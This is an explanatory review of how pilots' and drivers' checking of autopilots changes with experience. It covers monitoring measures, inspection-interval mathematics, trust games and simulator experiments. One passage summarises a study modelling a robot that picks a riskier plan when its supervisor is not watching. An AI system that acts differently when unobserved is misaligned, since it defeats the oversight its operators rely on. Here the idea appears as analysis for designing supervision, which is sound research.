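# How pilots and drivers change their checking of autopilots as they gain experience

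## What checking an autopilot involves and how it is measured

An autopilot steers an aircraft or another vehicle, and often controls its speed, without continuous input from a person. Airliners have had autopilots for decades, and many new cars now have something similar. Most of these systems still need a human supervisor, because equipment breaks and designers cannot foresee every situation. The supervisor has to check repeatedly that the system is still working properly. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began studying this checking in the late 1970s, when airlines were introducing new cockpit automation, and turned to drivers about thirty years later. They want to know whether people check more at the start of a flight or drive and in their first sessions with a system, how experience changes their checking, and whether anything can keep them testing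 a system that has worked well for months.

### What the automation does and what is left to the person

An aircraft's autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, altitude or rate of climb that the pilots have selected, or to follow a route they have entered into the flight management computer. The pilots choose the mode and targets and remain responsible for the result. In its certification policy ANM-99-01, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects the crew to notice when the autopilot is not controlling the flight path safely and to correct it in time. The policy cites older guidance that at least one pilot should monitor the aeroplane and its autopilot "at all times".

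Airline crews share this work between a pilot flying and a pilot monitoring. The *Flight Path Monitoring Guide* has separate task lists for autopilot on and autopilot off, even for a simple change of heading. Airlines also teach monitoring, and the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) includes it, along with manual flying, among the subjects for procedures and training. Drivers usually do this work alone and without such training.

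The usual vocabulary for cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Partial automation, or Level 2, steers and controls speed while the driver supervises throughout. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) gives Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise as examples. Conditional automation, or Level 3, drives without supervision in set conditions and alerts the driver to take over when they end. According to a one-page chart from SAE International (2021), a Level 2 driver "must constantly supervise", while a Level 3 driver must drive "when the feature requests". The Level 3 driver must also respond to vehicle failures that affect the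 driving, according to the standard's table of roles, which Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces.

Level 2 is the more pressing case because carmakers are backing away from Level 3. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), high cost, weak demand and the maker's liability while the system drives have made Level 3 hard to justify. BMW is dropping its version from this year's 7 Series. Level 2 systems are becoming more capable. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz planned to open early access to a point-to-point assistance system in some Californian cities in December 2026. Some newer systems start manoeuvres such as lane changes on their own, but the driver remains just as responsible. The Department for Transport warns policymakers against relying too heavily on research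 into older Level 2 systems when judging these newer ones. The same caution applies to most of what researchers know about checking.

Human supervisors need to respond to both system limits and system failures. At a system limit, the automation cannot handle a situation and issues a takeover request. In a system failure, the automation handles a situation wrongly while still displaying itself as active and giving no warning. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) distinguishes between the two in simulator studies of trust. This distinction is basic to checking because a supervisor who only waits for alerts can cope with announced limits but will not find a silent failure before its consequences arrive.

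Rules and standards describe what supervisors ought to do, so finding out what they actually do requires observation. SAE International (2018), in the previous edition of its standard, noted that a driver who fails to watch the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it".

### Three forms of check

A check, or retest, is anything an operator does to find out whether the automation is still working correctly. Checks take three main forms, which differ a good deal in what they can reveal and how much effort they require.

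The easiest check is a glance. A driver looks up to see that the car is in its lane, and a pilot reads the flight mode annunciator, a small display of the modes that are guiding the aircraft sideways and vertically. The FAA strongly recommends reading it after every change on the autopilot's control panel, according to *FAA's AC great advice for dealing with the Pilot-COMPUTER Interface*, a summary of the agency's advice by the consultancy JDA Solutions. This catches a common human error, selecting one mode and getting another. It is much less likely to catch a system failure, because the display then looks normal.

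Comparing the system's output with independent data takes more effort. In JDA Solutions' description, pilots cross-check altitude, airspeed, navigation and vertical path just as in manual flight, and confirm after each selection that the aircraft is following the intended path. A driver does something similar on noticing that the dashboard shows a speed limit of 80 where the roadside sign shows 50. The data must be independent because an altitude display and an autopilot that use the same faulty sensor will match even though both are wrong. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) mentions the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. A position fix from a separate instrument would have exposed the error at any point during that time.

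The third form of checking is a deliberate trial. A driver approaching a queue of stopped cars leaves the system on, holds a foot over the brake and waits to see whether the car slows down. A pilot trying an unfamiliar mode might engage it well above the ground and watch whether the aircraft levels off at the selected altitude. Of the three forms, only a trial gives evidence of how the system handles a hard situation before the operator has to depend on it there. It is also the only one that adds risk. The longer the driver waits before braking, the more the driver learns about the system and the less room is left to stop. The result also applies only to similar conditions, so a smooth stop behind a lorry at noon is poor evidence that the system will stop for a motorcycle at night.

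### Trust, reliance, monitoring and complacency

Everyday speech often treats these four as the same thing, and some research has too. Trust is the operator's belief that the automation will do what is needed. Lee and See classify it more precisely as an attitude. In their account, beliefs about the system shape this attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is that behaviour, meaning what the operator actually leaves to the automation. A pilot may trust the autopilot but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up is more work than flying the turn by hand. An overloaded pilot may also leave the autopilot on while doubting it.

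Monitoring is an ongoing series of checks on the automation and its surroundings. It can stay constant while trust in the automation rises. For example, an airline pilot whose procedures require reading the mode display after every selection may still read it after ten years without a surprise from the automation.

Complacency means checking less often than the system's real reliability and the stakes warrant, so a fall in checking is not enough to show complacency. A driver who looked at the lane markings every second on the first day, and looks somewhat less often after a month of faultless steering, may have been checking too much before and may be about right now. With an unreliable system, the same change would be a mistake. To identify complacency, a researcher therefore needs a standard for how often the operator should have looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced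 Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to supply one for a flight simulation. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks, which gives a best strategy against which to judge the participants.

Many experimenters have inferred complacency from a missed failure, but a sensible checker will miss some failures and a careless one will catch some by luck. Suppose a fault is visible for 10 seconds and the operator glances at regular intervals. Someone who looks every 30 seconds will catch it a third of the time, and someone who looks every 15 seconds will catch it two thirds of the time. An experimenter can therefore learn very little from one miss about how often the operator was looking, and nothing about how often it was reasonable to look.

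Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Operators may therefore neglect the autopilot because something else is urgent. In a passage from 2000 quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing signals, when the fault may lie in the design of the system. This is a fair objection to blaming the operator, but a badly designed display that discourages checking still leaves failures undetected.

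Calibration is the match between trust, or checking, and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also describe resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. Resolution is poor if a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Functional specificity is how far a person distinguishes among the system's functions and modes, for instance by trusting a car's speed control but doubting its steering. Both properties depend on the situations in which a person checks the system. A driver who has checked it only on clear motorways has little evidence about how it performs in other conditions.

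### Time scales and kinds of experience

"People check less over time" can mean at least three things. Checking may fall within a session, which is one flight, drive or experimental sitting. It may fall from one session to the next as the operator learns what to expect. It may also settle into habit over years.

Checking may decline within a drive because of fatigue or because the driver has learned to trust the autopilot. On a long watch, people get worse at spotting rare signals whatever they think of the equipment. A break lets the operator recover from fatigue while most of the learning stays, so comparing the opening minutes of successive sessions helps separate the two causes. If a driver checks less at the start of the fifth drive than at the start of the first, tiredness from the earlier drives is an unlikely explanation. If checking returns to its old level after every break, learned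 confidence is probably not the main cause of the decline within drives.

Changes in checking over several years are the hardest to interpret. Manufacturers change the software, so by the third year an owner may be using a different system from the one they learned on. Owners who dislike the automation also stop using it, so a sample of long-term users will over-represent people who trusted it from the start. The Department for Transport calls longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, essential because behaviour adapts and short trials cannot show how.

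Experience can mean task expertise, which is skill at flying or driving, or system experience, which is time spent with one particular automated system. A captain with 15,000 hours who moves to a new type of aircraft has a lot of task expertise but almost no system experience. She knows how fast a small loss of airspeed can become dangerous and which instrument will show it first, but she may not know that this autopilot drops out of a certain mode without much notice. A 19-year-old who has commuted for a year in a car with partial automation has a lot of system experience but little task expertise.

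Task expertise and experience with the system could easily affect checking in different ways. Task expertise helps a person choose where to look, so an expert may need fewer checks to get the same information. System experience shows a person how often the system has failed, which is a reason to check less if it has not failed and more if it has. Hours of use are only a crude measure of system experience, because someone who has seen three faults in a hundred hours has learned something different from someone who has seen none. A study that groups people only by flying hours or years of holding a licence cannot separate these effects.

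### The measures and what they miss

Researchers rarely count how often people retest an autopilot, and instead record something that tends to accompany checking. Each of the usual measures misses something different.

Eye tracking is the most common way to measure checking. Glance share is the proportion of time the eyes spend on a given area, such as the road ahead or the flight instruments, and glance length is how long each look lasts. Both measures are needed because people with the same glance share can look away for very different lengths of time. For example, two drivers might each spend 48 seconds of every minute looking at the road, a share of 80%, but one looks away six times for two seconds each and the other looks away once for 12 seconds. If a hazard becomes unavoidable five seconds after it becomes visible, the second driver could miss it for all five seconds while looking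 at a phone, whereas the first would always look back at the road before it became unavoidable.

Even a perfect record of where someone looks doesn't show why they looked. A driver may watch the road out of habit, or for the scenery, without checking whether the car is steering properly. Eye tracking also misses what people notice without a glance. Drivers can feel the car drifting or see it in their peripheral vision, and a pilot may hear the engines change. In a two-pilot cockpit, tracking one pilot's eyes also misses the other's checks.

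Some laboratory experiments come closer to measuring checking itself by hiding the raw data. The automation offers a diagnosis, and the operator can click to open the readings behind it before accepting it. The share of relevant readings opened is then a fairly direct measure of how much the operator compares the diagnosis with independent information. But an operator can open a reading without understanding it, and the experimenter has decided in advance which readings are relevant. Clicking also takes longer than looking at an ordinary instrument panel, so the absolute figures may not transfer to a cockpit.

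A car can easily sense a driver's hands on the wheel, but they are an unreliable sign of attention. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message, or watch closely with both hands in the lap. The law also affects how often drivers keep their hands on the wheel. S&P Global notes that mainland China prohibits hands-free driving, while the UN rules for advanced Level 2 systems allow it on highways if the car monitors the driver constantly. A car that monitors its driver gives alerts, called attention reminders, when its sensors suggest that the driver has stopped supervising. A driver who then returns a hand to the wheel or looks back at the road may be responding to the alert rather than doubting the automation.

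Trust ratings come from questionnaires, which researchers can easily repeat after every drive, but they measure attitude rather than behaviour. An average score also hides functional specificity, the differences in how much a driver trusts each function. A driver who would give the speed control nine out of ten and the steering three may answer "six" for the whole system.

Disengagements, when the operator switches the automation off, are a record of what people do, but usually not of why they do it. A driver may have lost confidence in the system or simply reached the exit. Lee and See point out that reliance is often graded, with many modes between on and off, so a pilot who switches from a fully programmed route to a simple heading hold has taken back part of the job without disengaging the automation. A disengagement log also misses deliberate tests that the automation passes. When a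 driver holds a foot over the brake to see whether the car will slow for a queue, the log records a disengagement only if the car fails to slow and the driver brakes. A driver who tests a good system every day can therefore have the same log as one who never tests it.

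## How often an operator should check, in theory

Distinguishing complacency from a reasonable decline in checking requires a theory of how often an operator should check. Engineers have worked on this question since the 1950s for two kinds of task that are both part of supervising an autopilot: watching instruments whose readings keep changing, and inspecting equipment that may have failed without any outward sign.

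### Uncertainty that grows between looks

In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a study for NASA, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) set out a theory of how people watch several instruments when their eyes can read only one at a time. After looking away from the altimeter, a pilot becomes less sure of the current altitude, because the aircraft may climb or sink and the pilot gradually forgets the exact reading. When this uncertainty passes a critical level, the pilot looks again. The critical level depends on the task. Someone who must report the exact altitude has to look more often than someone who only needs to know that it is within 200 feet of the target.

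The simplest version of the theory uses a result from communications engineering. To reconstruct a signal completely from separate readings, an observer needs at least two readings per cycle of its fastest fluctuation. An operator therefore needs to check a needle every 5 seconds if its fastest full cycle takes 10 seconds, and every 30 seconds if it takes a minute.

Most supervisors want to notice when a reading leaves its safe range, not to reconstruct the whole signal. For that purpose, the best time for the next look depends on the last reading. Senders and colleagues calculated this time for a randomly fluctuating signal whose statistics the observer knows. The best guess is that the reading will drift back towards its average, but the uncertainty around that guess grows with time. The observer looks again when the chance that the reading is past the limit reaches some small tolerated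 value. Suppose the limit is two standard deviations above the average, the observer tolerates a 1% chance, and the correlation between readings decays exponentially, falling to 37% after a minute. The observer can then wait 40 seconds after seeing the reading at its average, but only 8 seconds after seeing it halfway to the limit.

When an observer monitors several instruments, two may need checking at the same time. One has to wait, and the observer may miss what happens on it in the meantime. Senders and colleagues treat this as a queue. Some misses therefore come from the workload, even if the observer does everything right.

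In their experiments, the simple theory closely matched how often and how long people looked at each instrument. They called their more elaborate ideas untested and advised caution in using them. Practice seems to help. The TU Delft lecture slides *Cyber Ergonomics Sampling Behavior* cite a 1986 finding by Neville Moray that experienced observers are more sensitive to how the signals behave. But in the experiment behind *Supervisory sampling and control*, where participants predicted a randomly varying quantity and each reading had a cost, they departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways.

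These models suit an operator watching a process that changes. Under a working autopilot the altimeter hardly moves, so a rule based on the needle's movement would call for very few checks. But the operator also needs to know whether the autopilot is about to stop working, and a steady needle gives little information about that.

### The best interval for finding a hidden failure

The mathematics of hidden failures comes from work on maintenance, some of it military. In *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures*, Kamins (1960) worked out how often to test strategic and defence systems that fail at a constant rate. *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure* (Munford, 1976) sets out the usual assumptions: only an inspection reveals whether the system has failed; inspections take negligible time, do no harm and are always accurate; and a failed system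 stays failed until someone repairs it. The standard cost model assigns a fixed cost to each inspection and to each hour that a failure goes unnoticed.

Call the cost of a check c, the failure rate λ (in failures per hour) and the loss per hour of undetected failure L. An operator who checks every T hours spends c/T per hour on checking. If failures are rare, one is about equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so it lasts T/2 on average before the operator finds it, a result that *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also gives. Undetected failures therefore cost λLT/2 per hour, and the total cost per hour is

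c/T + λLT/2.

A longer interval saves on checks but lets failures last longer. The total is lowest where the two costs are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c/(λL)).

For example, a system might fail once in 10 hours on average, with c = 1 and L = 720, so that one check causes as much loss as five seconds of undetected failure. The best interval is then 10 minutes, at which checks and undetected failures each cause a loss of 6 units an hour. These numbers keep the arithmetic easy and don't describe any real autopilot.

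The operator loses little by checking much more or less often than this. Checking every 20 minutes, or every 5, raises the total loss only from 12 units to 15. So if a researcher finds people checking half as often as the formula recommends, their loss is fairly small, and the researcher would need good estimates of c, λ and L to call it a mistake.

The loss from a check includes the value of whatever else the operator could have been doing. If a busy radio makes that loss four times as large, the best interval between checks doubles. Some of the neglect that Parasuraman and Manzey found under competing tasks may therefore be reasonable. If a trial of the car's braking, with its added risk, carries 100 times the expected loss of a glance, then other things being equal the driver should do it a tenth as often.

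The loss L depends on the surroundings. Munford discusses fire-fighting equipment, whose failure matters only if a fire breaks out before the next inspection. L is then the loss from facing a fire without the equipment, multiplied by how often fires occur. Similarly, if a car can no longer detect stopped vehicles, the failure has no effect until the car meets one. L is therefore higher in dense traffic than on an empty road, so the driver should check more often in dense traffic, even if the system is equally reliable in both.

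Real checks can miss failures. To account for this, Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, multiply the best interval by approximately √((1−m)/(1+m)), where m is the probability that a check misses a failure. If each glance misses half of the failures, the best interval falls from 10 minutes to just under 6. This assumes that each glance has the same chance of catching a failure, regardless of earlier misses. That isn't true when a mode display looks normal throughout a system failure, because looking at it again won't reveal the problem.

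Kaio and Osaki also found that when checks can miss a failure and the failure rate is constant, the first wait should be longer than the later ones. In one of their examples, the first check is due after 15.1 units of time and the rest follow every 13.4. The first wait is longer because the operator knows that the system works at the start, but after a check that found nothing wrong, it may already have failed. Theory therefore supports checking more at the beginning only if the operator has something to learn about the system.

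Some failures also do their harm too quickly for the formula. A car that loses its lane may leave the road within seconds, so let D be the time from the start of the failure to the crash and K the cost of the crash. A driver who checks every T hours, with T longer than D, catches the failure in time with probability D/T. The cost per hour is

c/T + λK(1 − D/T).

If λKD, the expected crash cost from failures that begin within a period of length D, is greater than c, this total keeps falling as T shrinks to D. If λKD is smaller than c, the total keeps falling as T grows. The driver should therefore either look once every D or not check for this failure at all. A better reliability record doesn't change the best interval until λKD falls below c, at which point the driver should stop checking for this failure.

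This may partly explain why the best strategy in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* was the same whatever the automation's reliability. Applying the model to data from earlier experiments showed that people with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that complacency caused their poor monitoring.

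### Learning from a fault-free record

A new user doesn't know λ and has to estimate it. Statisticians often represent a belief about an unknown rate by a Gamma distribution, which two numbers define. These numbers, a and b, work roughly like an earlier record of a failures in b hours. After t further hours without a failure, the mean of the belief is a/(b+t). Putting this mean in place of λ gives

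T = √(2c(b+t)/(aL)),

so the best interval grows as √(b+t).

With a = 1, b = 10 hours, c = 1 and L = 720, the operator at first expects one failure in 10 hours and should check every 10 minutes. After 30 fault-free hours, the operator expects one failure in 40 hours and should check every 20 minutes. After 150 fault-free hours, the operator expects one failure in 160 hours and should check every 40 minutes. The operator makes about 120 checks in the first 30 hours and 240 in the next 120. The interval would double again, to 80 minutes, after another 480 fault-free hours.

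Most of this change happens over many sessions. During a first drive of one hour, the best interval lengthens by only 5%, from 10 minutes to 10.5. A user with a less firm initial opinion (a = 0.1, b = 1) would also start at 10 minutes but reach 14 after an hour. How steeply checking declines early on therefore depends on how much people think they know before they begin, which researchers seldom measure.

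Each failure the operator finds adds 1 to a. In the main example, a single failure after 150 hours shortens the interval from 40 minutes to about 28, still nearly three times the interval at the start. A software update can have a larger effect. If the new version might behave quite differently, the old record no longer counts, the belief goes back to a = 1 and b = 10, and the best interval returns to 10 minutes. If an update changes only the steering, the record of the speed control still counts, and a driver who distinguishes between the two could retest only the steering.

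This illustration rests on strong assumptions: checks are perfect, failures are rare enough that two seldom occur between checks, and the operator ignores how a check's result could improve later decisions. An operator who considered this would probably check somewhat more often at the start, when more of those decisions lie ahead. Also, t must include only hours that checks have confirmed. Someone who rides along for 100 hours without checking learns only that nothing has gone visibly wrong.

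For an operator who has no idea how often the system fails, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* offers a schedule that limits the worst possible outcome. The schedule needs no initial guess about the failure probability, but many operators may not want to be this cautious.

### Checking as a repeated game

People often describe trust as a way of saving effort. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, turned this idea into a strategy for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. A player loses 0.25 each time they check what the other did.

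Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for this game, begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, so it has to check every round. The trusting strategy works the same way until the other player's cooperative moves outnumber the defections by a threshold θ. From then on, the trusting player cooperates every round but checks each round only with probability p, and returns to tit-for-tat if a check reveals a defection.

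In the default version, θ is 3, p is 0.25 and the game lasts 50 rounds. A trusting player who meets a steady cooperator checks in the first 3 rounds and, on average, in a quarter of the other 47, for a total of 14.75 checks. A tit-for-tat player checks in all 50 rounds. Both players gain 50 from cooperation, but the trusting player loses about 3.7 of that to checking and the tit-for-tat player loses 12.5.

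Han and colleagues then calculated how these strategies would fare in a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better. Some players always cooperated, some always defected, and some cooperated only until the other player trusted them and then defected. Trusting was the most common strategy when each check lowered a player's payoff by up to about 0.3. When checks lowered the payoff by much more, players who always defected took over.

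How well trusting did also depended on the stakes and the length of the game. In games of 20 rounds, trusting did best at medium stakes. At very low stakes, the gains from cooperation were too small to make up for any checking, and at very high stakes, exploiters gained so much from a single betrayal that they won. In longer games, trusting could win even at high stakes, because many rounds of cooperation made up for the occasional betrayal.

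Checking too rarely also let exploiters spread. With p = 0.25, an exploiter defects for about 4 rounds on average before a check stops it, compared with about 18 of the 47 rounds when p = 0.05. When trusting players checked very seldom, exploiters became the most common type at intermediate checking costs. A moderate rate of checking was best, except when checks were free and it was best to check every round.

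An autopilot fits this game imperfectly because it has no interests of its own, so it won't wait for the driver to relax and then misbehave. Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019), in *To Monitor Or Not*, come somewhat closer with a robot that may choose a riskier plan that uses fewer resources when its supervisor isn't watching. They accept that robots lack human motives such as laziness, but argue that a robot might still have a reason to choose the riskier plan if it works for several supervisors or if its owner rents it out. In their game, the supervisor can keep the robot to the safe plan by checking occasionally, with the right probability.

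An ordinary autopilot fails just as often whether or not anyone is looking, so checks can find its failures but can't deter them. Regular checks therefore work better than random ones, which are useful against an opponent who might predict the timing. If the operator checks at completely random moments that are T apart on average, a failure goes undetected for T on average. Checking regularly, once every T, cuts that to T/2.

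### When the system or its surroundings can change

In the learning example, the interval between checks grows without limit because the operator assumes that the failure rate is fixed and only has to be discovered. This is a poor assumption, since updates, worn sensors and new roads can change the rate. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) examines what happens without it. The paper models a regulator looking for violations, but part of the analysis holds the violation rate fixed, and that part could equally describe a machine.

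The system in their model is in either a low-risk or a high-risk state, and the observer can't see which. Failures occur only in the high-risk state. If the state can never change, each uneventful stretch of checking makes the observer more confident that the risk is low, and eventually the observer stops checking for good. If the state can change, confidence has a limit. The belief p that the system is in the high-risk state changes, between detected failures, at the rate

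ρ_L(1−p) − ρ_H p − p(1−p)λy,

where ρ_L is the rate of switching from low to high risk, ρ_H the rate of switching back, λ the failure rate in the high-risk state and y the intensity of checking, from 0 to 1. The last term is what the observer learns from finding nothing. The other two allow for changes that the observer cannot see.

Suppose the system becomes risky at a rate of 0.01 per hour, becomes safe again at a rate of 0.09 per hour, and fails on average once an hour while it is risky. Without any checking, the observer should put the chance that the system is risky at 10%. Continuous checking that finds no failures lowers this to about 0.9%, but no lower. If the observer then stops checking, the chance rises to 6.7% within 10 hours.

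Che and colleagues found that, when the data are valuable enough, the best policy is never to stop checking entirely. Once the observer's belief falls to a threshold, the observer checks at a reduced rate, just often enough to hold it there. Checking only when the immediate benefit justifies the check does no better in the long run than ignoring the data, because the observer stops looking whenever the system seems safe and then doesn't notice when it gets worse. This is the main theoretical argument for periodic retesting. Even a check that finds nothing is useful, because it replaces outdated evidence.

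Reliability may also drift gradually. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) assumes that uncertainty about a system's reliability, measured as a variance, grows by q every week after an evaluation. If each unit of this variance costs κ per week and the evaluations are accurate, the best interval between them is √(2c/(κq)). The formula looks like the earlier one, but the interval does not change with experience, because a good record over the past year does not slow the drift over the coming month.

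They applied the idea to an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using human ratings of 2,611 interviews from March to August 2026. The agent's reliability shifted noticeably even between the software releases its makers had logged. After about five weeks, uncertainty about its current reliability was as large as the biggest change they had seen from a release. They call this estimate imprecise because it depends on a few sudden shifts, and it doesn't show how often anyone should retest an autopilot. The unlogged shifts are more relevant here, because an operator who retests only after announced updates would have missed them.

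An operator can allow for both learning and change by giving old evidence less weight over time. If the fault-free record in the worked example counts for at most 30 hours, the checking interval levels off at 20 minutes. A new setting has a similar effect to an update. A driver with 150 faultless hours on dry motorways who treats fog as an entirely new case should go back to checking every 10 minutes, even though the car hasn't changed. The models don't specify how much of the old record still applies, so that is a matter of judgement.

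### Predictions

The models differ in what they predict about checking.

| Model | During long fault-free use | After a break | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty grows after each look | Stays the same while the readings behave as before | One look to refresh memory, then as before | More often while a reading is near its limit |
| Operator learns a fixed failure rate | Falls quickly at first, then more and more slowly | Stays at its reduced level | Rises part of the way back |
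| Trust game | Drops once, then stays constant | Not part of the game | Returns to every round |
| System can change unseen | Falls to a floor | Rises, and rises more after a longer break | Rises sharply |

The length of a break can help to show whether a driver checks more afterwards because they are rested or because they worry that the system has changed. A night's sleep should cure most fatigue, so if rest is the cause, a further month away from the car should add little checking. If worry is the cause, the month should add more than the night. Once a driver has used the system for many hours, another fault-free hour barely changes their estimate of a fixed failure rate, so learning about that rate can't easily explain a steep fall in checking within a single drive.

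Task expertise could shorten the best interval between checks, even as a long fault-free record lengthens it. If the only drawback of a check is the time it takes, the best interval is half as long for a skilled pilot who can read the instruments in a quarter of the time.

If uncertainty drives checking, people should check more often after an autopilot update or a discovered fault, then less often as new fault-free hours accumulate. In the worked example, if an update fully resets an operator's belief about the autopilot, then 30 hours later the operator is back to checking every 20 minutes. A measure meant to keep people checking would therefore have to renew their uncertainty from time to time.

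## Laboratory experiments on repeated use

In a laboratory, experimenters can choose when the automation fails and record what people check before and after. This lets them test the theory's predictions that people check less the longer the automation runs without a fault, and more after it fails. However, participants usually use the automation for only a few hours, and most of them are students.

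### Counting checks on a simulated spacecraft

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey counted checks directly in *Misuse of automation* (2010). They had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which keeps oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within set ranges. The system ran by itself until something broke, such as a valve. A red alarm then came on and an automated aid offered a diagnosis. If the student accepted it, the aid carried out the repair, which took 60 seconds. If the diagnosis was wrong, the alarm stayed red and the student had to control the affected part by hand until a correct repair was complete.

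Before accepting a diagnosis, students could click to open tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings, each for 10 seconds at a time. Verifying a diagnosis required certain readings, and the experimenters measured what share of these each student opened. Alongside this checking, the students had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

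Before using the aid, the students spent about four hours learning to diagnose seven faults in the system without it, and passed a test on another day. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnoses. Four groups of 22 students then used it for either one or four 30-minute blocks, and it gave five correct diagnoses in each block. The aid also made a mistake at the very beginning for two of the groups, and at the end for all four.

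| What the aid did before the final mistake | Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 |
| 1 mistake, then 5 correct diagnoses | 0 of 22 |
| 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 |
| 1 mistake, then 20 correct diagnoses | 2 of 22 |

In the groups that worked for four blocks, checking did not fall significantly from block to block. Students who had seen an early mistake opened 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, and those who had not opened 92.0%. If each of the 20 diagnoses needed three readings, the first group would have skipped fewer than two readings per student in two hours, and the second about five. The gap was small but lasted the whole session. The groups differed more in their errors at the end, when 4.5% of the students who had seen an early mistake followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of those who had not.

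Longer use of a faultless aid didn't make this error more common. Among students who had seen no early mistake, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 after 20. These numbers are too small to show that experience helped, but they don't support the idea that using a faultless aid for two hours makes people careless.

The experiment doesn't show why an early mistake helped. The mistake may have made the students more doubtful, but it also let them practise recognising a wrong diagnosis, which they couldn't do in training because the aid was always right. The difference matters for autopilots, because practice with one kind of fault may not help a driver or pilot recognise another.

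### Which checks people drop

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, reported this experiment together with an earlier one in which some checking did decline. In the earlier experiment, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid for three 40-minute blocks, and 14 others worked without it. Over the three blocks, students with an aid opened fewer of the useful but nonessential readings but still opened about 93.5% of the necessary ones. They were mostly dropping checks they could do without, but a measure of total checking alone would have shown a decline that might have been called complacency.

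The students were also more likely to skip checks that took more effort. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, which needed two readings, and 91.1% for the hardest. To verify the hardest diagnoses, they had to intervene in the life-support system and watch how it responded, which is the closest these experiments came to a deliberate trial. Students whose aid carried out the repairs itself tended to open the readings but skip the interventions. If drivers behave similarly, they may keep glancing at the road long after they stop testing the system.

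The students probably checked more overall than they would have without instructions. In the earlier experiment, those with the most automated aid took about 21 seconds from the alarm to the repair order, including their checks. A wrong order would have added at least a 60-second repair and a second diagnosis, perhaps 80 seconds in all. A 20-second check therefore saves time on average only if the aid is wrong more than a quarter of the time. In the two-hour groups of the later experiment, which used the same aid, it was wrong at most twice in 22 diagnoses. The students may also have cared about the imaginary crew's oxygen, but the instruction to check everything is a likely reason they checked so much.

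### Two feedback loops

Reichenbach and colleagues expected two feedback loops to govern checking. In the positive loop, the aid's correct diagnoses raise trust, so the operator puts less effort into checking. Because the aid is usually right, this rarely causes problems, and the operator checks even less. In the negative loop, a mistake by the aid lowers trust and the operator checks more. They expected the negative loop to be much stronger.

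The students' trust ratings, on a ten-point scale, mostly followed this pattern. Without an early mistake, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell to slightly below its starting level when the aid failed at the end. After an early mistake, trust dropped sharply and was still low five correct diagnoses later. The researchers estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the mistake.

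Students who saw no early mistake came to trust the aid more but did not check it significantly less. Those who saw one gradually regained their trust but kept checking almost everything. Reichenbach and colleagues concluded that both loops had affected checking, but their results support the negative loop much better than the positive one. The positive loop requires higher trust to lead to less checking, and there was no clear sign of this. This effect might take longer than two hours to appear, or the instruction to check every diagnosis might have prevented it.

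The students may have learned about the aid's reliability even though their checking didn't decline. At each alarm they only had to decide whether a check was worth the effort, and that decision can stay the same as confidence grows, until a mistake seems too unlikely to justify checking.

### Looking without taking in

In the earlier experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed its one wrong diagnosis, including 11 who had opened all the necessary readings. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it wasn't too hard to recognise.

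While the aid was right, the students who later caught its mistake spent about as long on each reading as those who missed it. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading, while the others spent no longer than usual. The students who missed the mistake seem to have kept checking the readings as usual without comparing them with the diagnosis.

To test this explanation, the researchers stopped the later experiment as soon as each student had responded to the final wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of the 11 students who had followed the diagnosis, six had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the diagnosis were right, when it was much too low. The fifth student knew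 that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and couldn't clearly explain why he had accepted it. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings.

The students gave these answers after making their decision, so one who had just accepted a diagnosis might have misremembered a reading to fit it. Misremembering explains the earlier experiment less well, because there the timing came from the computer's record. Both experiments suggest that even an exact count of checks can overstate how much people learn from them. An early mistake by the aid might therefore help people take in what they look at, as well as making them look more.

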